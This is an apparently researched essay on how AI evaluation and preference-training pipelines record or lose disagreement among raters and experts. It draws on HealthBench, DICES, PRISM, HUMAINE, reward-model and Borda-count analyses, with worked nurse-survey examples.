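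OpenAI released the individual HealthBench judgments, so outsiders can study the disagreement, but the scores that companies quote don't include it. OpenAI labels one version of the test, HealthBench Consensus, "Validated by 2+ Physicians". Requiring a second physician to agree catches mistakes, but it also favors majority views. Suppose a criterion needs the support of two physicians chosen at random. A view that 70% of physicians hold would pass 49% of the time, and a view that 30% hold would pass 9% of the time, so the majority's advantage would grow from a little over two to one to more than five to one.

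The full version leaves more room for dissent because a physician who writes a rubric can include her own view. A model that follows the majority then loses points on that conversation, and the final score doesn't show why.

The successor, HealthBench Professional, has more physicians look at each example. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reviews the paper by Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) and describes how 190 physicians in 50 countries reduced 15,079 candidate examples to 525. One physician writes a conversation and its rubric, others review them, and a final adjudication stage resolves ambiguities. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. If the physicians disagree about whether to give a patient a result, they have to settle the disagreement before publication, and the rubric contains only their final decision. *InclusionMed* (2026), a benchmark for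 inclusive healthcare, carries over those decisions because it includes the 525 cases with their original scoring.

Soskin Hicks and colleagues also had physicians in the matching specialty answer the questions themselves, with unlimited time and web access. On questions about diagnosis and treatment, the physicians scored 42.7 out of 100, while ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 51.0. The physicians surely left things out, but some may also have lost points because they would treat the patient differently from the rubric's author. The score counts both as failures. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every physician's label because this would distinguish a model that is wrong from one whose answers match those of a minority of physicians.

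OpenAI put its conclusions about sensitive conversations into guides that describe ideal and undesired behavior, and trained the model with them. In the company's automated tests, the updated GPT-5 complied with the guides in 91% to 97% of difficult conversations, depending on the topic. The model thus follows the guides more consistently than the clinicians agree with one another. OpenAI says measuring disagreement helps it understand where professional opinions differ, but it gives no example in its post and doesn't say which opinions it adopted in the guides.

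GDPval's graders had to justify every choice. The team sorted their reasons into three kinds of failure (not following instructions, getting facts wrong and formatting badly) and published how often each model beat a human in each occupation. These results don't show whether graders in the same occupation disagreed about what good work looks like.

### Complaints become rules

STELA collected better evidence of dissent than any of the professional panels did. Before meeting, participants rated chatbot replies on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and gave their reasons. They then discussed the replies in groups of four to six and rated them again without seeing one another's ratings, so the second ratings would reveal whether a participant had agreed aloud without changing her mind.

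The article reports 38 rules for chatbots and how each group's rules divide among headings such as "helpful" and "impartial", but not how far those ratings diverged within any group. Two of the authors wrote the rules from what participants had found inappropriate and what they would have preferred. For example, one participant's comment that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" led to a rule against being rude or judgmental. If another participant thought the same reply was fine, that participant's comment produced no rule.

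This procedure protects some dissenters. The researchers didn't ask anyone to reach a consensus, and to be thorough they kept rules that only one of the two authors had noticed, so a lone participant who objected to something had a good chance of getting a rule. But the published list presents her objection as the group's, and it omits the view of a lone participant who approved of what everyone else disliked. A rule from the African American sessions could have had the support of all 11 people or just one.

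Bergman and colleagues then asked four outside experts, one for each group, to compare the rules with participants' statements. This check can reveal whether a rule distorts what participants said, but not how many of them wanted the rule.

Sometimes the group itself raised a minority's concerns. Participants in the women's sessions discussed a reply that attributed the wage gap to women taking time off to have children. They thought the reply was broadly accurate but left out women who can't have children or choose not to. Each group's first session ended with a question about what the examples had missed, and the researchers used the answers to choose examples for the second session.

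### Which rabbi, which Catholic

Anthropic doesn't name the groups it consulted, as the Associated Press noted in *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (ABC News, 2026). Its post doesn't measure disagreement either. A reader can't tell whether Judaism was represented by one Orthodox rabbi or ten people from different branches.

Elizabeth Dias of The New York Times interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers involved in the effort, for an article that also ran in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). She reports that Anthropic brought in dozens of scholars, had many of them sign nondisclosure agreements covering its unpublished research, and demanded that key aspects of many conversations stay confidential. Confidentiality keeps a priest's church from judging whether he represented it well, although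 he may speak more freely if nobody will quote him, and companies have ordinary reasons to protect research.

Dias's interviews show disagreement that Anthropic's post leaves out. Many participants told her they had arrived skeptical of the possibility, raised by the company's leaders, that Claude is conscious. Some remained uneasy, many left ready to take the question seriously, and at least a few were persuaded. They may have heard good arguments and been right to change their minds, but changing their minds makes them a worse guide to what other rabbis or evangelicals think, because those people weren't at the meetings.

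Anthropic says the work "isn't about aligning our models with any one tradition's worldview". It wants to learn how good character forms. In a session on neuroscience and character, for example, the discussion kept returning to mentors who act as an external conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool that returned a brief reminder of its ethical commitments, and Claude showed markedly less misaligned behavior in several internal tests. The company is still working out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing. Either way, the value of the mentor idea doesn't depend on how many believers would endorse it.

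The anthropologist Webb Keane told the Associated Press that if companies treat religion as a source of moral principles to extract, they risk prioritizing some traditions and distorting others. Seeing religion as a "rule book" suits the scriptural religions, mainly the Abrahamic ones, better than faiths whose followers don't see them primarily as systems of ethics. A company that consults 15 traditions to avoid aligning with any single one still has this problem if it asks all of them for rules.

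Keane warns about differences between traditions, but his warning also applies to differences within them. Scholars and clergy know their tradition's texts and doctrine, while many adherents live it in ways he describes as "messy, practical, ad hoc". A panel of theologians could report a church's teaching accurately and miss that half its members ignore it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, but for a divided church, an average could be a position that none of its members hold.

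Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, attended a meeting at Anthropic that included Christians from different denominations. She told the Associated Press that the rigor of the discussion impressed her. Including several denominations is better than having a single Christian seat, but a Methodist and a Catholic who disagree with each other may each hold the majority view in their own church.

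### The case for asking experts

A physician who worked on HealthBench might reply that nobody claimed to be running a poll, and that companies convene experts for what they know. One cardiologist can spot a dangerous drug combination that a thousand other people would miss, and if her reason is good, it doesn't matter how many colleagues thought of it. Clinical safety may also require a single standard. Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die should get a competent reply, whichever school of psychiatry the model draws from.

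This is a good answer for the chatbot's behavior, since ChatGPT can send only one message. It also works when a company claims only to have collected ideas and then tests them, as Anthropic did with the reminder.

The argument is weaker as a defense of what companies publish, because they can train one behavior and still record the dissent. OpenAI also claims more than expertise for its clinicians, saying it uses the network to "represent global views". That is a claim about other people's opinions, but a membership that has practiced in 60 countries provides descriptive representation at best.

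Many HealthBench criteria aren't purely clinical. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify the criteria as factual, procedural or normative (about what a good response ought to be like). By majority vote, about 70% were normative, although the models agreed with one another only moderately. Physicians disagreed slightly more often on cases with normative criteria. The HealthBench paper lists risk tolerance and communication style among the sources of disagreement. A physician knows better than a patient how likely a lump is to be cancer, but has no special authority on whether the patient should wait four days to hear about it.

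Disagreement among experts is useful information, even on questions that call for expertise. In June 2026, OpenAI reported an evaluation of 3,500 responses in which a panel of physicians rated answers from its GPT-5.5 Instant model above answers written by other physicians. The post gives no agreement rate. A hospital deciding how far to trust the model would want to know whether nearly all the panel preferred its answers or only a slim majority.

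### People who were never invited

A panel's agreement rate describes only the panel. Clinicians who distrust chatbots may decline to help build one, or a company may never ask them. These case reports therefore can't show how common a dissenting view is among people outside the panels.

Anthropic's research on workers comes closer to a headcount. In December, Anthropic (2025) published results from interviews with 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative fields. Those categories are too broad to show dissent within an occupation, since "scientists" groups chemists with epidemiologists.

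A separate analysis by Anthropic gives figures for each occupation. It plots the percentage of respondents who said AI was already replacing their role or was likely to do so soon. That percentage rose by 1.3 points for every 10-point increase in a measure of the occupation's exposure to AI. But the researchers coded what people said, so the remaining respondents can't all be counted as disagreeing. Some may not have mentioned losing their jobs because they weren't thinking about it.

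OpenAI already has a list of the HealthBench cases on which its physicians disagreed. It could send those cases to physicians who have never worked with the company and find out whether they disagree on them too.

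## Disagreement within groups in rater data

Most HealthBench cases had two graders, which is too few to show whether a profession is divided. In some other datasets, dozens of people, or even a hundred, judged the same conversation, and the researchers recorded each person's age, race and gender. Such data can show how much of the disagreement is between groups and how much is within them.

### Splitting the disagreement

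Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 nurses and 1,000 doctors whether its chatbot may release test results, and 30% of the nurses and 45% of the doctors say yes. The 15-point gap is about seven times its standard error, so a second survey would almost certainly find a gap too. The hospital could truthfully report that doctors are more willing than nurses to let the chatbot release results.

To see how much of the disagreement this gap explains, score each yes as 1 and each no as 0. The variance of the answers is p(1 − p), where *p* is the share of people who say yes. It splits exactly into a part within groups and a part between them:

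p(1 − p) = Σ w_g p_g(1 − p_g) + Σ w_g (p_g − p)²

Here w_g is group *g*'s share of all the people asked, and p_g is the share of that group who say yes. For the nurses and doctors, the total variance is 0.2344, of which 0.2288 lies within the two professions and 0.0056 between them. Occupation therefore accounts for about 2.4% of the disagreement. A nurse would disagree with a randomly chosen doctor 48% of the time and with another randomly chosen nurse 42% of the time. Surveying more people would make the hospital more certain of the gap between the professions but would not widen it.

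Real raters can differ by group much more than this and still disagree mostly within their groups. In one test conversation, a person tells a chatbot they are going to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when they return. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. The example illustrates a substantial racial difference, which is why they chose it. But seven Black raters did not call the conversation unsafe and nine White raters did, so by the formula above, only about 11% of the disagreement among those 48 people lies between the two groups.

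Gaps of that size may be unusual. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), US crowdworkers labeled social media posts about elections, and the links between their demographics and their labels were statistically detectable but generally small. For area of residence, Cramér's V, a measure of association, ranged from about 0.08 to 0.15. When a label is either applied or not, squaring V gives the share of the variance in labels that is between groups, here roughly 0.6% to 2.3%.

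### Three datasets

The lynching conversation comes from DICES, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built to study disagreement about chatbot safety and describe in *DICES Dataset* (2023). They note that most rating tasks use three to five raters per conversation. One part of DICES, DICES-350, has 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply. The same 123 people in the United States judged every conversation. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. Another part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India.

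*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of people. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant wrote a prompt, saw up to four answers and rated each one on a sliding scale from "terrible" to "perfect". Participants also described their values and explained what they liked or disliked.

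HUMAINE is much larger. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, then chose the better one or called a tie on five measures, including an overall winner.

| Dataset | Do different people judge the same item? | Main traits used or recorded |
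|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Yes, everyone judged all 350 conversations | Race or ethnicity, gender, age |
| PRISM | Occasionally, when participants wrote similar prompts | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment status |
| HUMAINE | Rarely, since participants chose their own topics | Country, age, ethnicity, politics |

DICES-350 is the best of the three for measuring dissent within a group, because people who disagree have read the same conversation. In PRISM, someone who asks about abortion and someone who asks for a recipe may prefer different models without disagreeing about anything. Kirk and colleagues did find some clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked. Even in these clusters, people preferred different answers.

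PRISM also shows that even the most popular model can lack majority support. In the US sample, the model that people chose most often had a 45% chance of being picked when they saw it beside three others.

### What a ranking by age leaves out

HUMAINE's main finding about groups is that model rankings vary more by age than by ethnicity or politics. Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older.

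A developer that tested only on young people would have been misled about what older people prefer. But a change in rank between age groups is weak evidence of how much people within either group agree. If 54% of younger people prefer model A to model B and only 46% of older people do, the two groups rank the models in opposite orders, but more than 99% of the variance in preference is still within the groups. Small differences can also change the ranks of models with similar scores, and many of the lower-ranked models in HUMAINE were statistically indistinguishable.

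HUMAINE's statistical model also hides some disagreement within groups. It starts from a score for each AI model and adds one adjustment for the participant's age, one for ethnicity and one for politics. The adjustment for being 18 to 34 is therefore the same for a Republican and a Democrat. If young Republicans agreed with older people while young Democrats did not, the published age adjustment would be an average of the two young groups. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, warns that pooling people toward demographic groups can flatten the variation inside those groups.

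HUMAINE probably can't show how stable its participants' preferences were, either. It contains 119,890 judgments, about five per participant. If each of the five measures counts as one judgment, most people compared only one pair of models. One comparison can't show whether a 60-year-old who chose Magistral had an unusual but stable preference or would have chosen differently the next day.

### Which groups hold together

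Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose a way to measure whether a group has a view of its own. They compare how well its members agree with one another and how well they agree with everyone else. For agreement within a group they use Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of reliability between raters:

in-group cohesion = 1 − (observed disagreement between pairs of members) / (disagreement expected by chance)

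A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If pairs of nurses disagree 32% of the time and chance would give 40%, cohesion is 0.2. Cross-group cohesion uses the same calculation on pairs made up of one member and one outsider. The *Group Association Index* (GAI) is the ratio of the two:

GAI = in-group cohesion / cross-group cohesion

A GAI above 1 means that a group's members agree with one another more than with outsiders. A GAI below 1 means the opposite, which suggests that the group contains subgroups that its label doesn't distinguish. To check whether a score could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the score.

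These are some of their results for DICES-350, using the 104 raters who remained after quality checks.

| Group | Raters | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| All White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.908 |
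| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

White raters as a whole look slightly less cohesive than average, but the men were relatively cohesive and the women much more divided. The men called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. A developer who averaged the ratings of all White raters would get a result that described neither the men nor the women well. Neither age nor gender on its own was significantly associated with how people rated.

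Even in the most cohesive group here, Latine women, pairs of raters disagreed about three-quarters as often as chance would predict (a score of 0.238). Prabhakaran and colleagues caution that alpha may overcorrect in this dataset, where "safe" was about twice as common as "unsafe", and their other measures showed much higher agreement. The groups are also very small. Of the GAI scores in the table, only the one for White men, which rests on nine people, stayed significant after a correction for testing many groups.

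Stronger group patterns appeared in D3, a set of social media posts that about 4,300 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. Raters from North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa all agreed with their own region noticeably more than with others. Raters from what the paper calls the Sinosphere did not, with a GAI of 1.002. But that regional figure obscured a difference by age. Sinosphere raters over 50 tended to agree with one another, with a GAI of 2.225, while those aged 30 to 50 were sharply divided, with a GAI of 0.405.

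A low GAI can also come from carelessness. Suppose all attentive raters agree with one another equally well, inside and outside the group, and two of a group's nine members click at random. Their clicking affects 15 of the 36 pairs within the group, or 42%, but only 22% of the pairs between group members and attentive outsiders. That alone lowers the GAI to 0.75, about the figure for White women, although that group has 16 members and would need more than two careless raters to reach it. A score as low as the Asian women's would require three or four of the nine to click at random. That seems unlikely after a quality check, but less extreme carelessness could account for part of the low score.

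### How much does a label predict?

Researchers disagree about how much a rater's demographics explain. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, start from the position that "annotators are not fungible". They collected 45,000 judgments, on tasks such as rating offensiveness and politeness, from a sample of 1,484 people that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Two years later, a paper they co-wrote with others found that demographics were of little use for predicting individual ratings.

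An earlier paper, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023), tested whether information about raters' demographic groups helps a model predict their toxicity ratings. The data came from 5,002 people who had each judged about 22 comments. The starting model had a separate part for each rater, trained on that person's own ratings. A second model added a part shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. A control model had the same structure, but with people shuffled among the groups at random. For women, the accuracy score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. The differences were not significant for any group.

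The *ecological fallacy* in the title is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each of its members. The researchers still expect demographic information to help more when the comments are about the raters' own groups, for example if gay raters judged homophobic posts.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including DICES-350. When the training data included other ratings by the same person, giving the model that person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions. Giving it only an ID number for the person improved them much more, and adding the traits to the ID made no substantial difference. The traits barely helped when the training data included no ratings by that person.

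To find out why the traits had helped with familiar raters, the researchers separated raters with a unique combination of traits from those with a common one. The gains came mainly from raters with unique combinations. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her. The model had learned how individual raters tend to respond, and there was little sign that it had learned anything about the groups they belong to.

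Results from DiADEM seem to suggest the opposite. Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) built this model in *Learning Who Disagrees* to learn how much weight to give each demographic trait when predicting disagreement. The model gave race and age the most weight on both DICES and VOICED, a dataset about political offense. On DICES, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.75.

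For the most part, the two sets of results measure different things. DiADEM's weights rank demographic traits against one another, so race can rank first and still add little predictive information beyond a person's own rating history. The correlation of 0.75 measures how well the model tracks disagreement, and a model can predict which conversations divide people without predicting who will be on which side. Orlikowski and colleagues scored their models on how well they predicted each person's rating. In the hospital example, the best guess is no for both nurses and doctors, so learning someone's occupation never changes the guess, even though the gap between the professions is real.

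The analysis of DICES by Homan and colleagues fits this reading. A statistical model given only the rater and conversation for each rating explained 58.8% of the variance. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised that to 60.4%. Those added factors explained 28% by themselves, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of demographics, because the phases used different conversations and ratings differed more by phase than by any other added factor. Race and gender had no clear effect separately, though some combinations of the two did.

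The findings still partly conflict over new raters. If race carries a signal that applies to people in general, it should have improved Orlikowski and colleagues' predictions at least a little for DICES raters their model had never seen. About 100 people may be too few to learn such a pattern from, or DiADEM may partly be identifying individuals from their demographics. Five racial categories, two genders and three age bands make 30 combinations, so on average only three or four DICES raters share each one. Testing DiADEM on raters held out of its training would help settle this. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) found that demographics improved predictions mainly where there was enough training data, the training and test raters had similar demographics, and the test raters disagreed a lot. Results from a single dataset may therefore not carry over to others.

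### A check against values research

Outside AI, Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz found in 2011 that for most values, people differ far more within countries than between them. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) provides a closer comparison for rater data. In its regressions, people's background variables explained less than 10% of the variation in ratings for many language tasks.

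These results make it unlikely that any broad label captures most of a person's views, but they don't show how much an occupation captures. Nurses choose their profession, train together and learn shared rules about what to tell patients. Their profession could predict their answer about test results better than their country predicts their values, or worse if the rules leave room for judgment.

Raters may still fall into a few camps that cut across demographic groups. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes each rater's values in a written profile, then sorts raters by which profile best predicts their ratings. On DICES, two profiles preserved 60% of the usable information about how raters differed, and eight did about as well as one per rater. If that holds up, much of the dissent within demographic groups is systematic.

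### Dissent or carelessness

The variation that group labels don't explain includes raters' mistakes, so most of the disagreement within groups could come from people clicking without reading. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from errors and badly designed tasks.

Asking people the same question twice can also show how much of the disagreement is stable. If 30 of 100 nurses say yes and are firm dissenters, all 30 should say yes again two weeks later. If instead every nurse wavers and says yes three times in ten, only about nine of those 30 will repeat their answer. For cases in between, let *q* be the share of all nurses who switch sides between the two rounds. If the overall yes share stays the same, then

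stable share of the variance = 1 − q / (2p(1 − p))

If *p* is 0.3 and 10.5% of nurses switch answers between rounds, three-quarters of the variance reflects lasting differences between nurses. The calculation counts nurses who change their minds after reflection as unstable and those who repeat an answer they remember as stable, so the result depends on how long the wait between rounds is.

As in HealthBench, no rater in DICES judged the same conversation twice. In the model by Homan and colleagues, the rater's general habits and the conversation together leave about 40% of the variance unexplained, and without repeat judgments, nobody can say how much of that is error.

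Comparing a rater's answers across many items can partly make up for this. About 22% of the conversations in DICES-350 concern race, and if a rater objects to the lynching reply and to other jokes about racial violence, but not to jokes about cats, she is probably applying a principle. The 2025 results from Orlikowski and colleagues are similar evidence, because a model given some of a person's ratings can predict that person's ratings of other texts. But answers can be predictable without being considered, as when a rater clicks "safe" every time.

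Raters' reasons help with such cases. In DICES, raters have to say what kind of problem they see, so a researcher can tell an objection about bias from one about misinformation. The overall label of "unsafe" merges these objections, so two raters can seem to agree when they objected to different things. PRISM participants wrote an average of 29 words of feedback on each conversation. Written feedback can also show that a rater thought about the question. A nurse who writes "he waited four days for a normal result", for example, clearly did, however she voted.

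### What quality filters remove

Before analyzing DICES-350, the researchers dropped 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Someone who spends only a few seconds on each of 350 conversations is not expressing a considered view. Giving every conversation the same label is a less certain sign of low-quality work, because a person with a very high threshold for harm might sincerely judge them all safe.

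Disagreement with other raters is a riskier sign of unreliability. Homan and colleagues flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, kept giving the same response or took an odd amount of time. They then inspected those raters' answers by hand before removing anyone. Without that inspection, the disagreement test could remove a minority view. If 100 nurses split 70–30 on a question, a nurse in the majority agrees with about 70% of her colleagues and a nurse in the minority with about 29%. A rule that removed everyone below 50% would delete all 30 dissenters and make the nurses appear unanimous.

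The DICES counts before and after the check show that it removed a larger share of some groups than others. It removed 14 of 61 men and 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. Careless work could explain all of these differences, and with only 19 removals, some of the unevenness is chance. The check can't have produced the Latine raters' cohesion, since it removed none of them. It may have raised the score for White men by removing those who disagreed with the rest.

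In DICES-350, the expert label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of conversations, usually because the expert saw a danger that most raters did not. A developer who checked raters against the expert's answers and dropped those who disagreed would often be dropping raters for agreeing with the majority.

*NUTMEG* (2025) offers a more careful statistical filter. It estimates each rater's competence while allowing for consistent differences between groups, so a group that sees offense where others don't keeps its own label. But a rater who disagrees with her own group may still get a low competence estimate.

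HUMAINE's check poses less risk to dissenters. An AI model monitored conversations for one-word messages, repeated pasting and other signs of low effort, warned participants who showed them, and removed those participants after three warnings. The check affected less than 1.6% of the sample and did not depend on which AI model anyone preferred. Developers could also repeat a few questions and judge raters by whether they give the same answers each time. The published DICES data include the answers of the removed raters, so others can see whether the filter changed the result.

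### Nobody asked what they do for a living

None of the three large datasets can show what nurses think. PRISM records whether people have a job but not what the job is. DICES and HUMAINE sort people by traits such as age and race. Orlikowski and colleagues found that gender, age, race and education were the only traits recorded in all five of their datasets.

HealthBench and GDPval have the opposite gap, since they select people by occupation but have only a few of them judge each item.

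Adding a question about occupation would take little effort, but it would put raters' privacy at risk. Some raters in *Beyond Demographics* have unique profiles, which shows that a few traits can single out one person, and "nurse" plus an age, a race and a small town could easily identify someone. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, propose modeling disagreement both across and within groups using only each rater's group membership. That exposes less about individuals, but if one person's answers aren't linked, researchers can't check whether a dissenting nurse is consistent. PRISM attaches a pseudonymous ID to every rating, which makes that check possible without publishing names.

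## Training experiments with divided groups

A model can reflect only the majority's views even when its training data records every rater's answer. Researchers have looked for where in training this happens and tried methods to prevent it. Most of their experiments compare groups with each other, so a method that works well for nurses as a whole, for example, may still do nothing for nurses who disagree with most of their colleagues.

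### From 70 votes to one behavior

When 70 of 100 nurses want the chatbot to hold a test result back and 30 want it released, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the two answers' scores about 0.85 apart. Training reaches that gap in small steps. The scores start out equal, so P, the predicted chance that a nurse prefers holding back, is 50%. Each vote for holding back then raises the gap in proportion to 1 − P, and each vote for releasing lowers it in proportion to P:

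push on the gap = 70 × (1 − P) − 30 × P

The push is +20 at P = 0.5, +10 at P = 0.6, and zero at P = 0.7, where the gap stops growing. If the developer takes a majority vote first, all 100 labels favor holding back. The push is then 100 × (1 − P), which never reaches zero, so the gap keeps growing until some other limit stops it.

The next stage tunes the chatbot toward high scores, with a penalty for straying from the starting model. In the standard setup the penalty has a weight, β. The best chatbot under that penalty gives each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β). If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, the 0.85 gap leads to these results:

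| β | Chance that the chatbot holds the result back |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

All three rows use the same reward model, which reflects the dissent. With the weakest penalty, though, only about one patient in 4,800 would get the answer that 30% of the nurses wanted.

### Reward models on contested questions

In this example, the reward model has a smaller gap for a divided group than for a unanimous one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that trained reward models mostly lack this difference. They used the individual ratings from two public datasets, MultiPref, which has four raters per pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which people had only slight preferences.

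The team trained Bradley–Terry reward models on majority labels and on all individual ratings, then tested them on about 500 new pairs from each dataset. Confidence here means the average probability the model gave to the answer it scored higher.

| Dataset and training labels | Confidence where raters agreed | Confidence where raters diverged | Score for spotting divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
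| MultiPref, majority | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.458 |
| MultiPref, all ratings | 0.669 | 0.663 | 0.438 |
| HelpSteer2, majority | 0.751 | 0.722 | 0.482 |
| HelpSteer2, all ratings | 0.718 | 0.678 | 0.489 |

The last column shows the chance that the model's scores identify the divided pair when one divided pair and one agreed pair are picked at random. All four models scored slightly below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. Training on every rating lowered the models' confidence on agreed pairs as well as divided ones.

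The nurse calculation assumes 100 votes on a single question. A real reward model has only a few votes per pair and must then score answers nobody has rated. It can therefore identify a contested question only by learning from the text which subjects divide people, which these models apparently hadn't done.

Zhang and colleagues got better results with reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. On MultiPref, the score for spotting divided pairs rose to 0.615 with no loss of accuracy in picking the preferred answer. On HelpSteer2, the best version scored 0.648. Both figures are better than chance, but a developer using such a model to find contested questions would still miss many of them.

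Much of the disagreement in these datasets was about style. When the researchers coded a sample by hand, answer length played a part in 38% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Whether the model should have refused played a part in only about 5%. A preference for short answers does not make a nurse a dissenter within her profession, and the study did not sort raters into stakeholder groups. Its results therefore show how reward models handle split votes in general.

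### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model computes when it has no information about who is rating. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as her job or how she read the instructions. They proved that under these conditions a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, provided that raters compare all pairs equally often and there is enough data:

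Borda count of an answer = the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers

With two answers, this is a majority vote. With more, the result depends on which other answers the developer included. Suppose 70 nurses rank holding results back first, releasing only normal results second, and releasing everything with an explanation third. The other 30 rank releasing only normal results first, releasing everything with an explanation second, and holding results back third. The developer later adds a fourth answer, releasing everything without an explanation, which every nurse ranks just below releasing everything with one.

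| Answer | Borda count with three answers | Borda count with four |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Release normal results only | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Release everything, explained | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Release everything, unexplained | – | 0.10 |

No nurse has changed her mind, but the compromise now has the highest score. The 70 nurses could put their favorite back on top by pretending to like the compromise least. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

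The Borda count also ignores how much people care. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Leaving it out spares them a minor inconvenience and greatly harms poorer students. But every comparison counts the same, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grant. Likewise, the 30 nurses who want results released may feel strongly, while the 70 have only a mild preference. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone. It also warns that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because it favors whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

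The researchers' partial remedy was to predict a distribution of scores, as Zhang and colleagues later did with a different training method. They tested it on a dataset in which half of the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful. When they trained on each half separately, the text of the answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in predicted scores. When they combined the halves, the figure fell to 53%, so the method detected the conflict without any label for it. But the conflict was between two sets of instructions that the researchers already knew about. A wide distribution of scores among nurses would show that something divides them, but not what it is or who is on each side.

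Comparisons alone can't establish how wide the distribution is. In models of this type, the share who prefer answer A depends on the difference between the two average scores divided by their combined spread. A 70% share fits a difference of 0.52 with a spread of 1 as well as it fits a difference of 5.2 with a spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes adding two yes-or-no labels per answer, which record whether its value exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. For the nurses, the labels could answer "Is this answer acceptable?" and "Is this answer very good?", which are easy questions to add and useful in themselves.

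### An experiment with 1,095 raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used real raters to test how different ways of handling disagreement change a trained model. The study, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, compared the five aggregation rules described earlier for the nurses, which range from keeping every rating to requiring full consensus.

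The team recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings in total. The 1,761 different responses had about three raters each on average, and raters disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models with direct preference optimization, a method that tunes a model on preferences without a separate reward model. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results and agreed with human experts' judgments 85% of the time.

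In one experiment, they trained separate models on the ratings of different social groups.

| Groups compared | Quality measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the paper describes them as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Conservative and Black participants had rated the same responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, respectively, and lenient ratings probably give training less to correct. The differences don't mean that either group wanted colder chatbots.

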